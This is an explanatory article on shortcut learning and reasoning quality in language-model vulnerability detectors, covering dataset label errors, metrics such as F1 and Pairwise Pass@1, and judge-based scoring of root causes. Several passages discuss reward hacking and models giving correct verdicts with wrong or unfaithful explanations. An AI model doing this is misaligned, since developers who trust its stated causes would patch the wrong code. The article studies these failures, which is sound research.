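# Reasoning quality and shortcut learning in models trained to detect code vulnerabilities

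## How vulnerability detectors are trained to explain their verdicts

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to crash it, read data they have no right to, or take control of the machine it runs on. Vulnerability detection means finding such flaws by examining the code. Security engineers do this by hand and with automatic analysis tools, and in the past few years researchers have trained language models to do it too. These models read source code, write out an analysis (the reasoning trace), and end with a verdict of vulnerable or not vulnerable.

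Checking a detector's verdict only requires comparing it with the code's existing label, while checking its analysis takes an expert, or at least another model with a reference answer. Much of the training and testing has therefore looked only at the verdict, which allows models to learn shortcuts, meaning features of the data that predict the label or behaviours that earn a reward without any analysis of the flaw. The models in this research are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and many are small, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of December 2026.

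### One missing check

Many computers keep their firmware on a flash chip that the processor reaches over a simple connection called SPI. The Linux kernel includes a driver (code that operates one kind of hardware) for Intel's SPI controllers. Westerberg (2024), in *spi*, a change to the kernel named after that connection, made the driver give a second flash chip its own name (dots stand for arguments that don't matter here):

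```c
pdata->name = devm_kasprintf(..., "%s-chip1", ...);
pdata->nr_parts = 1;
```

The function `devm_kasprintf` reserves memory, writes text into it (here the device's name followed by "-chip1") and returns a pointer, which is the address of that text. If memory runs out, it returns NULL, a pointer value that doesn't point to anything, according to the manual page Debian's *devm_kasprintf* (2017). Code that later tries to use a NULL pointer as an address will usually crash. The driver stores the result without checking it, although the same change reserves memory just before and just after these lines and checks the result both times.

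That missing test is the root cause, the specific defect that makes the code vulnerable. Almost seven months later Han (2024), in *spi*, a patch under the same heading, supplied it:

```c
if (!pdata->name)
        return -ENOMEM;
```

After the patch, the function returns an out-of-memory error code if the pointer is NULL. The code before and after such a fix forms a vulnerable–patched pair, which researchers use to test detectors for shortcuts.

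The flaw received its own entry, CVE-2024-46769, in September 2024. A CVE is the public record of one known vulnerability, while a CWE is a category of weakness that any number of CVEs can share. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-46769* (2024), lists the flaw under CWE-476, NULL Pointer Dereference (dereferencing a pointer means following it). Spain's cybersecurity institute rates its severity as medium, 5.5 out of 10, in INCIBE's *CVE-2024-46769* (2024).

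Now suppose two models analyse the unpatched function. The first writes something like this (both traces are invented):

> `devm_kasprintf` returns NULL when it cannot allocate memory. The driver stores the result in `pdata->name` without checking it, though it does check the two neighbouring allocations. If the allocation fails, the driver continues with a NULL name that later code may dereference, so the driver is vulnerable.

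And the other:

> The call writes a device name of unknown length into a buffer without checking its bounds. A long name will overflow the buffer and corrupt the memory next to it, so the code is vulnerable.

Both verdicts match the label, but the overflow in the second trace cannot happen. The kernel routine in the patch archived by Openwall (2014) measures the formatted text before it reserves any memory, so the buffer is always large enough. A model could just as easily have reported a memory leak. That would also be wrong, because the kernel frees this kind of memory automatically when the driver detaches from the device, as a comment in the source code at Woboq explains. A developer who believed the second trace would limit the length of the name and fail to add the missing test.

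*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a function in which a call to `strncpy`, which copies text, reads past the end of its source. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but it attributed the vulnerability to a call to `sprintf` and described the faulty `strncpy` call as "good practice".

The last step of the sound analysis of the Intel driver is also open to question. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026), which uses this CVE as a case study, states that later use of the name leads to a NULL pointer dereference and potentially a crash. But the kernel's general driver for SPI flash chips (source at codebrowser.dev) tests whether the name is NULL before using it and falls back on a default. The header file at Elixir Cross Referencer also documents the name as optional. So the Intel driver's missing check may never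 have caused a crash, at least by that route.

Linux kernel developers often can't tell whether a bug is exploitable when they fix it, and for that reason the kernel documentation's *CVEs* page calls the team that assigns CVE numbers "overly cautious". An LWN article objects that people take this passage too literally, and that only flaws with a possible security risk get a number. The label "vulnerable" here means that somebody fixed a bug that looked as if it might matter for security. A model that noticed the missing check, worked out that the code that usually reads the name tolerates NULL, and answered "not vulnerable" would get no credit, though its analysis might be the most careful of any model's.

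### From labels to written analyses

Early machine-learning detectors were classifiers that took in code and output a label without any analysis. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes their progression from traditional statistical models to deep neural networks and then to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It argues that these detectors mostly matched patterns, generalized poorly to unfamiliar programs, and were too small to handle anything but short, simple functions. In practice, engineers kept using program-analysis tools such as CodeQL, which searches code with hand-written queries, and AFL++, which runs a program on many generated inputs.

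General-purpose language models made it possible to ask for the reasoning behind a verdict as well as the verdict itself. Researchers first used prompts alone, then moved on to training. According to Li and colleagues, the 2024 system VulLLM learned to detect, classify and explain vulnerabilities together, and by 2025 other groups were training detectors on pairs of better and worse analyses or by reinforcement learning.

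Lu and colleagues describe a classifier as a model that maps a piece of code $C$ to a verdict $Y$, which is 0 or 1, and is trained to maximise $P(Y \mid C)$, the probability it gives to the right verdict. They want a model that also produces a reasoning trace $R$, which identifies the root cause of the vulnerability and what triggers it. This model would be trained to maximise $P(Y, R \mid C)$.

Li and colleagues give the model a C or C++ function and some context (type definitions, global variables and the code of functions it calls). They instruct the model to work through the function step by step, report only what the code supports, list any vulnerabilities with their CWE numbers, and finish with either HAS_VUL or NO_VUL. The average input is about 2,200 tokens (word fragments), more than half of them context. The context matters because without the code for `devm_kasprintf`, for example,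 the model has to rely on what it learned about that function in training or guess what it does.

Developers need the explanation because a verdict alone gives them little to act on. Lu and colleagues describe vulnerability management as a sequence in which engineers find a candidate flaw, work out why and how an attacker could exploit it, then confirm that understanding with a working exploit or a patch. An exploit or patch based on the wrong root cause won't be valid. Nie and colleagues point out that even a bare CWE label is useful for triage, which means deciding which reports to deal with first.

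Nie and colleagues also argue that a model that never writes out its reasoning may fall back on pattern matching and learn shortcuts, while one that reasons about program states should cope better with unfamiliar code. This is plausible, but the overflow trace above is also written-out reasoning, so writing out the reasoning may not be enough to prevent shortcuts.

### Three kinds of training

All of the methods start from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and code, and adjust it further.

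The simplest method is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers collect example answers, each containing a trace and a verdict, and train the model to make every token of the example more probable given the code and the tokens before it. The examples usually come from a larger "teacher" model; Nie and colleagues used two, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The student model learns whatever is in the examples, so if they include the overflow trace, it will learn to write traces like that. Another limit, which Li and colleagues stress, is that a model trained only on good answers gets no practice at telling good from bad, and vulnerable and patched code may differ by only two lines.

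Preference training supplies that contrast by giving the model two answers to the same question, one better and one worse, and widening the gap between their probabilities. For the Intel driver, the sound analysis would be the better answer and the overflow explanation the worse one, provided that whoever ranks them judges the reasoning and not just the verdict, which is the same in both. The pairs are usually fixed before training. As the model improves, it stops making the mistakes in those pairs and starts making new ones that they don't cover.

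In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, the most common variant in this field, scores each answer relative to others to the same question. Developers don't have to write example answers, but they do have to decide what to reward. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a sound analysis earns the same reward as an unsound one that reaches the same verdict.

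Compute requirements have influenced which training methods researchers try. Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model and report that all their imitation and preference runs together took about 16 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took about 384. Nie and colleagues chose imitation partly because it needs less compute. They also expected reinforcement learning to be unstable and prone to reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure) if the reward covered only the final verdict.

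### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose that a model examines 200 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable and 100 are not, with these made-up results:

| | Model answers "vulnerable" | Model answers "not vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | 60 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) |
| Non-vulnerable code | 30 false positives (FP) | 70 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 60 out of 90 or 67%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that it catches, TP / (TP + FN), here 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-vulnerable functions that it calls vulnerable, FP / (FP + TN), here 30%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

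$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{120}{120 + 30 + 40} \approx 63\%$$

Papers most often report F1, which can be badly misleading. A program that always answers "vulnerable" would have 100 true positives, 100 false positives and no false negatives on this test. Its F1 would be 67%, higher than the model's, but its false positive rate of 100% makes the problem obvious.

Precision also depends on how common vulnerabilities are in the code under test. A model with 60% recall and a 30% false positive rate has 67% precision on a test set that is half vulnerable code. On 10,000 functions of which 100 are vulnerable, the same model catches 60 and raises 2,970 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 2%. Scores from a balanced test set are therefore a poor guide to how many of a tool's alarms would be worth a developer's time.

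### Three questions about one answer

None of these metrics depends on what the model wrote before its verdict. They would be the same even if 25 of the 60 true positives in the table rested on overflows that don't exist in the code. A label is enough to check the verdict, but checking the stated root cause requires comparing the reasoning trace with a reference account of the flaw, such as the CVE description and the patch.

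An explanation can name the correct root cause without being what researchers call faithful, which means that the stated reasoning produced the verdict. For example, a model trained on many vulnerable functions that call `devm_kasprintf` might learn to treat the name itself as a sign of trouble. It could then settle on "vulnerable" as soon as the name appears, and only afterward write an explanation about the missing NULL check. The verdict and root cause would both be correct, but the explanation would have played no part in the decision, and the same model could well flag a function that does check the pointer.

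The notation of Lu and colleagues helps to show why this is possible. For a model that writes its trace before its verdict, the probability of the pair splits into two factors:

$$P(Y, R \mid C) = P(R \mid C)\; P(Y \mid R, C)$$

The last factor conditions the verdict on both the code $C$ and the trace, so the verdict can depend on the trace, on the code directly, or on both. Training that raises the probability of good pairs doesn't by itself determine which, and even a careful expert can't tell by reading the trace. Finding out requires changing the trace, or changing the code in a way that should or shouldn't matter, and checking whether the verdict changes.

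## How labels and datasets make shortcuts possible

Training favours verdicts that don't depend on the written analysis whenever a feature of the code other than the flaw predicts the label. Public datasets contain many such features, mostly by accident, because of how researchers collect and label the code.

### From a fix to a label

Han's patch to the Intel driver is easy to label because it changes one function. A researcher can reasonably label the old version "vulnerable" and the new version "not vulnerable". *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the builders of large datasets automate this step. They collect fix commits (a commit is a recorded set of changes to a project's code) from sources such as the National Vulnerability Database. For every function that a commit changed, they label the old version as vulnerable and the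 new version as non-vulnerable. They also label the functions that the commit did not change as non-vulnerable.

A fix often changes functions that had nothing wrong with them. Suppose a function overflows a buffer because it doesn't know the buffer's size. The fix adds a size parameter, so the developer also has to edit every function that calls the overflowing function, and all of those callers enter the dataset as vulnerable.

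Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how often such errors occur. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. They read the commit and any CVE report to judge whether each function was the source of a vulnerability. They found that 39 of the functions from BigVul were, along with 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Knock-on edits like the size parameter explained between 38% and 66% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset, and others came from changes to spacing or comments. In Devign, more than half of the wrong labels came from errors in identifying fix commits, which the dataset's builders did by searching commit messages for security-related keywords.

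Estimates of label accuracy vary widely. For Devign, Ding and colleagues put it at 24%, while Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, confirmed 68 labels out of 100. These estimates depend heavily on how strict the judges are, and the two researchers in the 300-function study initially agreed on only 82% of the functions. Even by the higher estimate for Devign, about a third of the labels are wrong or doubtful.

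A caller mislabelled as vulnerable contains no flaw for the model to find. To match the label, the model has to use something else that functions in security fixes share, perhaps their size or the part of the program they belong to.

### Copies, comments and names

Developers often copy code, so the same function can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can then label the test copy from memory. Ignoring differences in spacing, Ding and colleagues found training-set copies of 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in the CVEfixes dataset and 12.7% of those in BigVul. DiverseVul's deduplication treated copies with different spacing as different functions, so 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions still had copies in the training set. BigVul also contains identical functions with opposite labels.

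Random splits leak information too. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split spreads those functions across the training and test sets. It can also place a patched function in the training set and its vulnerable version in the test set.

The text of a synthetic test program may reveal whether its code is vulnerable. The Juliet test suite, published by the US standards agency NIST, has 64,295 C and C++ test cases in 118 CWE categories, according to *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026). Each case contains a flawed function called `bad()` and a corrected one called `good()`, so a model that sees those names can tell them apart by name alone. Nie and colleagues, who trained on Juliet, therefore removed the comments and disguised the function names and printed messages. Risse and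 Böhme found a similar clue in the VulDeePecker dataset, where the word "bad" appeared in comments above vulnerable functions.

Cleaning up each example may not be enough, because a dataset can leak labels even when no single example does, as *ROMEO* (2021) points out. *ROMEO* trains detectors on Juliet programs in assembly language (a readable form of machine instructions). In one Juliet category, CWE-546 ("suspicious comment"), the flaw is the comment itself, which is lost when the program is translated into assembly. A detector that still recognized these cases would have to be using a leak. *ROMEO* reports no sign of such a leak.

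### What better labels changed

Ding and colleagues built a dataset called PrimeVul to remove these problems. They merged four older datasets, deleted duplicates after stripping out the spacing, and labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two conditions:

- It is the only function that the fix changed.
- The description in the National Vulnerability Database names it, or names its file and the fix changed no other function there.

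Manual checks found that 86% of the labels were correct under the one-function rule and 92% under the other rule. The team also split the data by date, using the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept each commit within a single set.

StarCoder2, an open code model with seven billion parameters, reached an F1 of 68% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it as a classifier on BigVul. The same BigVul-trained model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul instead raised this only to 18%. Part of the drop occurs because F1 tends to fall when vulnerable code is rarer. But vulnerable code makes up 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set and 4.5% of BigVul, a difference too small to explain most of the drop. Wrong labels, duplicates and random splits probably all inflated the BigVul score, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

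The one-function rule also leaves out flaws whose fixes span several functions, so PrimeVul's labels are more accurate partly because its vulnerabilities are simpler.

### Size and vocabulary

Even with perfect labels, vulnerable and benign functions may differ in ways unrelated to the flaw. Most benign examples are functions that no security fix changed, and they may be shorter or do simpler jobs. Devign draws on only two projects, the media library FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. If vulnerable functions were more common in one project than the other, a model could also score higher just by recognizing that project's naming style.

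To test how far such features can go, Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, only on how often each word appeared in a function. The classifier had no information about word order, so it couldn't analyze what the code does. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the classifier's F1 with the best published results Risse and colleagues found, and with the F1 of a program that labels every function vulnerable, calculated from each dataset's share of vulnerable functions.

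| Dataset | Best published model | Word counts only | Always "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96% | 86% | 9% |
| Devign | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| DiverseVul | 48% | 11% | 10% |

The BigVul result is strong evidence that the dataset rewards shortcuts, because a classifier that can't analyse code achieves most of the top score. The F1 score on Devign means little, since always answering "vulnerable" gives a higher one. Accuracy is more informative there, with word counts reaching 63%, compared with 68% for the best model and about 52% for always answering "not vulnerable". On DiverseVul, word counts are almost useless, so the better models must be using something other than simple vocabulary. Risse and colleagues say they showed only that the datasets can be exploited in this way, not that published detectors do so.

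Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, reduced each function in PrimeVul to 23 numbers, such as its counts of local variables, loops and pointer operations, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier reached an F1 of 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best of five language models they fine-tuned for the task, and about 4% for random guessing. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the 23-metric score. So even though PrimeVul was cleaned, a model can still do about as well on it as these detectors by measuring a function's size and complexity.

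Similar scores don't prove that the language models work the same way. To find out, Weissberg and colleagues took earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history. For each change they recorded the shift in a model's prediction, $\Delta y$, and fitted a linear regression that predicts this shift from the changes in the 23 metrics. Writing $\Delta s$ for the regression's prediction, they calculated

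$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\Delta y - \Delta s)^2}{\sum (\Delta y - \overline{\Delta y})^2}$$

which is the share of the variation in the model's shifts that the metrics account for. It was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, all fairly small models. For the two seven-billion-parameter models it was close to zero. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models use other simple features, because a deeper analysis should have produced better scores.

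The study calls the dependence in the small models causal, which seems a little strong. Real commits change what the code does as well as its size, so a prediction could change for good reasons when the metrics do. All five models are also classifiers that give a verdict without any written reasoning. The study is better evidence about PrimeVul, which later detectors also train on, than about those detectors.

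### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Risse and colleagues reviewed 81 papers from leading venues between 2020 and 2024 and found that 88% defined vulnerability detection as deciding whether a single function, shown by itself, is vulnerable. Often the function alone doesn't provide enough information to decide. For example, one function in DiverseVul divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if the value is zero. If every caller checks for zero first, there's no vulnerability, but the callers aren't in the dataset.

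The two researchers confirmed that 151 of the 300 functions were vulnerable. All 151 cases required information from outside the function, usually the behaviour of another function or the possible values of an argument. The team also took 90 functions labelled secure and, for 82 of them, invented surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

The same code could correctly be labeled vulnerable or safe, depending on other code that isn't in the model's input. In these cases, analyzing the input can't settle which label is right, but training still rewards matching the label, which pushes the model towards shortcuts based on whatever happens to correlate with it.

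"Needs context" is a broad category, though. A function that divides by an unchecked parameter is more suspicious than one that doesn't, and an experienced reviewer could make a reasonable guess about its callers. The finding means that nobody can be certain such a function is vulnerable from its code alone, but some of what a model learns from isolated functions could still be useful.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025; a different group from Li, Yu and Wang) argue in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that models would do better with the missing code. Their main example, CVE-2017-7875, is in a function that collects a message in pieces and keeps its total length in a variable that can't hold more than 65,535. A longer message makes the stored length wrap around, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The patch switches to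 a larger number type.

Given only the patched function, OpenAI's GPT-4o called it vulnerable because `erealloc`, which reserves the memory, might fail and return NULL. The concern was sensible, but `erealloc` ends the program if it fails instead of returning NULL. Given the vulnerable version and the code for `erealloc`, GPT-4o again answered "vulnerable", which matched the label. But the reason it gave was that the input might be shorter than 12 bytes, and it missed the overflow.

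Li, Xu and colleagues assembled 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, along with relevant surrounding code such as type declarations and the functions that each one calls, up to two levels deep. This context averages about 13,200 tokens, compared with 1,600 for the functions themselves. The researchers tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs. Given only the function, most models were 50% to 55% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Given the context as well, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

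Context can't take all the credit for that gain, because two other things changed:

- **Hints.** The prompts mark the statements and parameters connected to the known flaw and tell the model to restrict its analysis to them. The marks don't give away the verdict, but in practice nobody has them before finding the flaw.
- **Scoring.** The stricter scoring requires the right root cause for vulnerable code. For patched code it is more forgiving. If the model raises an alarm about some unrelated problem, it gets up to four rounds of feedback telling it to ignore that problem and look again.

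A smaller analysis in the same paper gives stronger evidence that the model was reading the code. Li, Xu and colleagues examined 21 cases where DeepSeek-R1 raised a false alarm on patched code and DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, did not. DeepSeek-R1 overlooked the patch in only two cases. In the other 19, it discussed the patch but wrongly decided that it was insufficient, which is a mistake in reasoning and doesn't look like a shortcut. Context can come from the benchmark, or the detector can retrieve surrounding code itself, as a later section describes.

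### Edits that should not matter

Another way to expose a shortcut is to edit the code without changing its meaning and see whether the model's prediction changes. Risse and Böhme tested six high-scoring classifiers of the time with 11 edits of this kind, such as renaming the function, reordering its parameters or inserting code that never runs.

Renaming changed accuracy on Devign by about one percentage point or less. Adding an empty function and a call to it lowered accuracy by 2 to 18 points, depending on the classifier. Pasting code from the training set into a comment, where it can't affect the program, lowered it by 2 to 12 points. Averaged over all the changes, accuracy on Devign fell by 2.5 points.

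The usual remedy is to also train on edited code. This recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance when the training edits were the same as the test edits. When they were different, the average loss on Devign grew from 2.5 points to 3.2. The classifiers had apparently learned to ignore one particular edit rather than irrelevant changes in general, so removing shortcuts one at a time may not work.

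### Why pairs are not enough

Vulnerable–patched pairs look like a better remedy because both versions come from the same project, do the same job and are nearly the same length. When Risse and Böhme tested their six classifiers on such pairs, average accuracy fell from 66% to 43%. A classifier that always made the same prediction for both versions would score 50%, so these classifiers must have got more pairs backwards than right.

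The pairs came from Devign, however, and inherited its labels. Ding and colleagues judged only 36% of the pairs' "vulnerable" labels to be correct. If they are right, even a perfect detector would have scored only about 68%, because in most pairs it would have found no vulnerability in either version.

PrimeVul's pairs are cleaner. The vulnerable and patched versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text, and a model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 got 2% of pairs right and called both versions benign in 88%. GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, got 13% right, below the 23% that random guessing achieved. Its score was low partly because it called both versions vulnerable in more than half of the pairs. When its two verdicts differed, they were correct about 61% of the time, so it did pick up a weak signal from the patches.

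Ding and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on three benign functions for every vulnerable one. Afterwards, the model labeled both versions benign in 91% of pairs, more often than before. They concluded that it had learned the ratio in the data instead of the flaws.

Pairs work well as a test but less well as training data. The classifiers that Risse and Böhme trained on pairs reached 60% accuracy on new pairs but only 56% on the ordinary Devign test set, where always answering "not vulnerable" would score about 54%.

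Nie and colleagues tried using patched functions as their only benign examples, but the attempt failed. A patched function often differs from its vulnerable version by a single added assertion (a line that stops the program if some condition fails), and they report that this made it easy for the model to learn shortcuts. A model could learn, for example, that code with an extra check is safe and code without one is vulnerable. It would then raise false alarms on ordinary functions that never needed the check. Some of the patches were also unsound, so code labelled benign still contained a flaw. This is their explanation for the failure, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it is consistent with the poor transfer that Risse and Böhme measured.

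To address this, they added ordinary benign functions, such as simple utilities and well-tested core components. They also used language models and human reviewers to filter PrimeVul, because training on the original version had produced poor models. They attributed the poor results to wrong labels and missing context.

A model trained only on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions can use signs of the patch as a shortcut. Adding ordinary, unrelated functions makes this cue less reliable, but it brings back some of the differences in length and purpose that pairing was meant to remove. The model can then use the size or subject of the code as a shortcut, though less reliably than if the dataset had no pairs. Mixing the two kinds of data eliminates neither problem. TrapEval, a test with both paired and unpaired datasets, is covered in the section on what fine-tuning teaches.

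## Scoring the reasoning separately from the verdict

None of the datasets described so far fully rules out shortcuts, so researchers also look for them in a model's answers by checking whether the root cause it names is the real one. An expert can do this by hand for a few hundred answers. For thousands, researchers use a judge model, a language model that compares each reasoning trace with a reference account of the flaw.

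### An early version

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, built an automatic test of this kind called SecLLMHolmes. They ran eight models on 228 pieces of C and Python code: 48 they wrote themselves, 30 from real projects and 150 edited variants. Security experts wrote a 100-word account of why each piece was or wasn't vulnerable.

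GPT-4 summarized the reasoning in each answer, and the researchers compared that summary with the experts' account in three ways: by the words they shared, by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and by asking GPT-4 whether they agreed. Reasoning that passed at least two of these checks counted as correct. When the researchers reviewed 50 summaries by hand, word overlap had given the right result for 43 and GPT-4 for 48. Word overlap can miss contradictions, since "the code checks the length" and "the code never checks the length" share nearly all their words.

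One of their examples shows how close a wrong explanation can come to the right one. A function replaces special characters in a text with longer codes, and reserves a buffer with room for four characters per input character. But an ampersand becomes five characters (`&amp;`), so a text full of ampersands overflows the buffer. Google's codechat-bison correctly reported an out-of-bounds write, but wrongly attributed it to a missing check on the input's length. The function does check the length, a few lines earlier.

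Ullah and colleagues summarized such cases with a Correct Reasoning Rate, which considers only the correct verdicts that came with an explanation and gives the share whose explanation was also correct. The rate can be misleadingly high for a model that often gives no explanation. With one prompt, codechat-bison gave 24 correct verdicts, explained 15 of them and got 14 of those explanations right. Its rate was 93%, although only 58% of its correct verdicts came with a correct explanation.

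### What the judge reads

Li and colleagues give their judge the detector's analysis, the CVE description, the message that the developer wrote to accompany the fix, and the diff (the lines that the fix removed and added). The judge doesn't see the whole function. For vulnerable code it writes a short justification and chooses one of three options:

- **Correct:** the analysis calls the code vulnerable and its root cause agrees with the reference. Reporting additional flaws is allowed.
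- **Partially incorrect:** the analysis calls the code vulnerable but gives a different root cause.
- **Incorrect:** the analysis calls the code safe.

Only the first option earns credit. For the Intel driver, the diff shows a new NULL test after the call to `devm_kasprintf`, so the judge should accept the trace about the missing check and mark the overflow trace "partially incorrect". The prompt also includes a warning against an easy mistake, which is to forget that the detector analysed the code without the developer's repair shown in the diff.

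Lu and colleagues used a more detailed reference. They had GPT-5 read the CVE description, the fix, the developers' discussions and screenshots from bug reports, then write up the root cause. GPT-5 flagged 94 of the 5,078 CVEs because the evidence was thin or contradictory. Two of the researchers reviewed these, settled 14 and discarded the other 80. They also worked out the root causes of 100 unflagged CVEs without looking at GPT-5's version, and their conclusions matched GPT-5's in all 100 cases.

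GPT-5 also judged the answers. It labelled an answer MATCH if the stated root cause agreed with the reference, and MISMATCH if the answer attributed the flaw to the wrong variable, function or check, left out an essential causal link, or was too generic to be about that code in particular. It did not grade the intermediate steps, so an answer with a mistake in one of them could still be a MATCH.

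### When a correct verdict counts as a miss

With these labels, Lu and colleagues redefine the four outcomes from which precision, recall and F1 are calculated:

| Code | Model's verdict | Stated reasoning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Match | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False negative |
| Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Any | False negative |
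| Patched | Not vulnerable | Any | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False positive |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Match | True negative |

The important change is in the second row. Ordinary scoring counts Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the faulty `strncpy` call as a success, although the model blamed `sprintf`. Scoring the reasoning separately makes it a miss, because a developer who followed the explanation would rewrite the `sprintf` call and leave the out-of-bounds read in place.

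In the last row, Lu and colleagues treat some answers that raise an alarm about patched code as signs of understanding, which looks odd. These answers either leave out the repaired flaw or describe the repair correctly, and Lu and colleagues mention only 14 of them.

To see how much the new scoring can matter, return to the made-up detector from the first section, with 25 of its 60 true positives resting on imaginary overflows. Those 25 become false negatives, leaving 35 true positives and 65 false negatives, while the 30 false positives stay as they were:

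$$\text{reasoning } F1 = \frac{2 \times 35}{2 \times 35 + 30 + 65} \approx 42\%$$

The ordinary F1 was 63%. Recall drops from 60% to 35%, while the false positive rate stays at 30%.

### Scoring pairs

A score based on single functions still depends heavily on how often a model flags code as vulnerable, as the title of *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) states. Scoring vulnerable–patched pairs reduces this problem. *Let the Trial Begin* (2025) lists PrimeVul's four possible results for a pair: both verdicts right, both "vulnerable", both "benign", or the two reversed. *AEGIS* (2026) also reports the share of pairs a model gets right minus the share it reverses. Random guessing would average zero on that measure, as would always answering "vulnerable".

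All of these measures use only the verdicts. Pairwise Pass@1, the main metric of Li and colleagues, also requires the right root cause. They take $N$ vulnerable–patched pairs and sample $k$ answer pairs for each, where an answer pair is one answer about the vulnerable version and one about the patched version. They set $p_{i,j}$ to 1 if answer pair $j$ for code pair $i$ finds the target flaw in the vulnerable version and reports it absent from the patched one, and to 0 otherwise. Then

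$$\text{Pairwise Pass@1} = \frac{\text{number of answer pairs with } p_{i,j} = 1}{N \times k}$$

They use eight samples, but four are enough for an example. Suppose a model gives these answers about the Intel driver:

| Sample | Vulnerable version | Patched version | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing NULL check | No flaw | 1 |
| 2 | Missing NULL check | Missing NULL check | 0 |
| 3 | Buffer overflow | No flaw | 0 |
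| 4 | Missing NULL check | Buffer overflow | 1 |

If the model also fails all four samples on a second code pair, its Pairwise Pass@1 is 2 out of 8, or 25%. Scoring only the verdicts would give the same total but credit samples 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 4. Sample 3 reaches the right verdicts but bases them on an overflow that doesn't exist. Sample 4 raises a false alarm about the patched code, but it gets credit when the reasoning is scored because the judge checks only whether the *target* flaw is gone.

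Li and colleagues also report Pairwise Pass@8, the share of code pairs for which at least one of eight answer pairs succeeds. It is always at least as high as Pairwise Pass@1 and indicates what a model can find given several attempts, though a user would still have to work out which attempt was right.

Random guessing would score lower here than the 25% it achieves on verdict-only pairs, because a guess would also have to name the flaw. DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, had the highest Pairwise Pass@1 in the comparison, at 22.5%.

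### Ten models and 114 vulnerabilities

Lu and colleagues tested ten models, ranging from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used the 100 CVEs whose root causes they had confirmed and the 14 they had settled by hand. Each CVE had a vulnerable and a patched version, making 228 samples. They ran each model on every sample twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the CWE to look for.

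| | Basic prompt | CWE given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,280 | 2,280 | 4,560 |
| Correct verdicts | 1,172 (51.4%) | 1,222 (53.6%) | 2,394 (52.5%) |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasoning | 406 | 319 | 725 |
| Share of correct verdicts | 34.6% | 26.1% | 30.3% |

The 30.3% is the study's main result, but the models' 52.5% accuracy matters just as much. Half of the samples are vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the correct verdicts must therefore have been luck, and a lucky verdict will usually come with a poor explanation. A detector that was right 95% of the time would have far fewer lucky verdicts, so the 30.3% shouldn't be generalized to stronger models.

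The mismatch figure also covers correct verdicts that code was safe, not just correct alarms. Only 2,280 of the answers were about vulnerable code, so some of the 2,394 correct verdicts must have been about patched code. For those, a mismatch presumably means that the model explained badly why the code was safe. That is still a failure of analysis, but it won't lead a developer to repair the wrong line.

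The F1 scores avoid this ambiguity. For Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, ordinary F1 was about 60% to 65%, while reasoning F1 ranged from about 29% to 50% across the two prompts. The gap was larger for small models. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B would look like a sensitive detector if judged only on its verdicts, because it called more than 80% of the vulnerable functions vulnerable, but it named the right cause in fewer than 10%.

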